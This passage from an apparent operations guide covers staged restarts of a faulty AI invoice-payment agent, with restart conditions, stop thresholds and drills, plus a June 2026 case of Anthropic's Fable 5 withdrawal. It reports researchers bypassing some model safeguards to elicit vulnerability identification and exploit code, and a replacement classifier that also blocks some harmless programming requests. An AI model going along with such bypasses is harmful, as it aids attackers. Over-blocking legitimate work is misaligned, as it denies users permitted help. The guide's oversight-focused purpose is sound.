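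Birch should stop the agent before changing its version, and test the older version on a copy with the live settings. After installing the older version, the engineer should check that every machine runs it.

### Conditions for a restart

Birch's controller, who approves the restart, needs written conditions to judge it by. Alder's controller needs them too, though there is less to prove because Alder's tool can't pay anyone.

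| Condition | What Alder must show | What Birch must show |
|---|---|---|
| The cause is known or bounded | Which suggestions could be wrong | The same, and which actions the agent could take as a result |
| The repairs have passed a check | No wrong suggestion is still on display or waiting to post | The ledger, saved notes and task list agree with the bank's records |
| A test reproduces the fault | Version 14 fails it and the returning version passes | The same, and each test payment leaves only once |
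| A named person approves | The controller signs for the version and its known weaknesses | The same, after the engineer has tested the stop |
| The return is staged | Clerks check every foreign amount against the invoice at first | Clerks approve every foreign payment at first |

A fault is *bounded* when the company knows which work it could and couldn't affect. Birch can restart version 13 once its search has shown that only version 14 misreads currencies, even if the software company needs weeks to find the faulty line of code.

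Birch also doesn't have to wait for every refund, which may take months. But it must finish repairing everything the agent will read, and it should already have checked all 180 corrected entries and a sample of the others.

For the test, the engineer can rerun version 14 on the 240 foreign invoices from the search. It should get the same 180 wrong. If it doesn't, the test is missing something, perhaps a live setting, and another version's success on it proves little. If Birch plans to install a corrected version 15 instead of version 13, the test should include foreign invoices that the software company hasn't seen, because the fix may work only on the known examples.

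Alder's clerks can catch some of the tool's remaining errors, but they corrected only 60 of version 14's 180 errors, so Alder should first test them with a few planted ones. It should also leave automatic posting off until the tool has proved reliable. Birch has no clerk between the agent and the bank, so it must show that the whole chain works, from reading the invoice to sending the payment once. A copy with no connection to the bank can't test the last step, so the engineer can send a few small real payments and check them on the bank's list.

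### Domestic invoices first

The fault affected only foreign currencies, so Birch can let the agent resume domestic invoices first. If Birch receives 200 invoices a day, the agent takes back about 188. The clerks keep the other 12, which take them about two hours. Birch should treat an invoice as domestic only if the supplier has a US address and the purchase order is in US dollars, because the supplier in Ohio bills in Canadian dollars.

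In the next stage, the agent prepares foreign payments and a clerk approves each one, because a good week with domestic invoices is no evidence that the agent can read invoices in pesos. The agent should pay foreign suppliers alone only after that stage.

AWS instead suggests sending 5% to 10% of all work to a new version at first. At Birch, that would be 10 to 20 invoices a day, about one of them foreign, so the currency fault could go unnoticed for weeks. A random sample is better for finding faults that nobody suspects, and Birch could use one if version 15 also changes other things.

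The threshold for stopping the agent should be lower while it is being returned to service. Birch normally stops it after three wrong amounts in 20 foreign payments. If the fix is only partial and 10% of foreign amounts are still wrong, a batch of 20 has a 32% chance of reaching three errors but a 61% chance of reaching two. A threshold of two also causes more false alarms. At the normal error rate of 2%, about 6% of batches reach two errors, compared with 0.7% that reach three. Over five batches, or about eight working days, Birch has roughly a one in four chance of stopping a sound agent. That is acceptable while clerks are still available to take over. Any misread currency should stop the foreign payments at once, because the restart depended on that fault being gone.

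### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026 and then brought them back in stages, a rare public example of a staged return. The company had released both on 9 June. Mythos 5 was very good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, so only a small group of trusted organisations could use it. Fable 5, which was open to the general public, was the same underlying model with stronger safeguards.

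Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of those safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a weakness. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic, and that its chief executive raised the matter with the US Treasury Secretary on 11 June.

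The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic received the next day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes an official who said the government had spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said a call at 1 p.m. gave the company 90 minutes to do so but no details of the threat. A formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, and users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

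The models returned in two stages. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that on 26 June the government let more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5, in a letter that didn't mention Fable 5. On 30 June the government lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the withdrawal. Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards, probably because the government could list the organisations that would use it.

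Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more of the harmless requests made in routine programming, and passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Fable 5 therefore kept its name but behaved differently, and a company that had built a tool on it would have needed to test the tool again.

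### Whether the withdrawal was justified

The government said it feared that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the order rested on the government's own assessment of the risk and not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed that other departments had conducted no review and said the law didn't require one. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have acted if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and either fixed the problem or paused access.

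Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a clear legal process based on technical facts. It argues that the bypass was narrow and that withdrawing models over such findings would stop almost every new release in the industry. In Anthropic's later tests, weaker models found the same weaknesses, and every model tested could write the same demonstration.

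Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results, but it also showed Amazon's report to an outside expert, Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked only what people defending a system would normally ask, and that the government's response was out of proportion. She later joined other security specialists in asking the government to lift the controls. The commentator thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, agrees that there was no real bypass but still thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down. He argues that a government claiming an emergency deserves some deference at first, but that people must then examine its evidence.

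On the Friday, officials had a report from a credible company and little time to check it, so a short pause was defensible even if the report was probably wrong. On the public evidence, the case for continuing the pause over the following weeks is much weaker, because the government has published no finding that Fable 5 gave attackers anything they couldn't get from other models. The government may have secret evidence, but outsiders can't assess it.

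The legal basis is also uncertain. Export-control specialists told Reuters that the export rules don't cover remote use, which is how people use AI models. A legal researcher told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground".

Perez points out that the return was staged and depended on evidence, but the two sides negotiated the conditions in private after the stop. Herrera and Nolan cite press reports that officials at first wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no developer can provide. A restart condition that no version can meet amounts to a permanent ban. The eventual condition was that the new classifier block the reported technique, which was at least achievable.

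The government also kept the right to stop the models again "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic breaks its commitments, according to a letter quoted by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman. This serves as a lower trigger, but it's too vague for anyone to predict when it would apply. Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for judging such bypasses. It would score each technique on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. With an agreed scale in June, the two sides could at least have argued about the same questions.

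### Drills and what to measure

Birch can test its procedure before it needs it. AWS recommends discussing the emergency steps every three months, without carrying them out, and running a full drill in a test system twice a year. For the drill, Birch could plant 40 wrong invoices in a copy of its system and ask staff to find and repair the damage. The results might look like this:

| Measure | How Birch calculates it | Result |
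|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | From the first wrong amount or warning to the first report | 4 hours |
| Time to stop | From the first report to the last payment that leaves | 25 minutes |
| Share of affected records found | Records found ÷ records planted | 34 of 40, or 85% |
| Share restored | Records correctly restored ÷ records planted | 30 of 40, or 75% |

Birch should calculate the last two shares by dividing by all 40 planted records. If it divided the 30 repairs by the 34 records found, the result would be 88%, and a team that found only two records and repaired both would score 100%. After a real fault, nobody knows how many records are wrong, so Birch can only estimate the share found, by checking a sample. It should also count any correct records that staff damaged during the repair.

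The time taken to notice a failure should be measured from the first warning, even if nobody read it. Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about the error on the morning of its failure, starting about an hour and a half before the market opened and all before trading began. Nobody acted on them, because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts. A drill that everyone expects also makes this time look too short, so Birch could instead hide a few test invoices among the real ones, from an invented supplier that the bank will refuse to pay.

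Drills carry their own risk. Over a weekend in October 2011, Knight used test data to practise recovering from a disaster. On Monday, one of its trading desks was still using that data to quote prices, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Birch should label every test record and have someone confirm that none remain before work resumes.

AWS cites no studies showing that drills shorten a stop or help staff find more records. Birch can collect its own evidence by recording these four measures at each drill, with a different fault and different people on duty each time. A single improvement from 25 minutes to 10 may only mean that a more experienced clerk was on duty. If the share of records found is still about 85% after several drills, the cause is more likely a gap in the log than a lack of practice.
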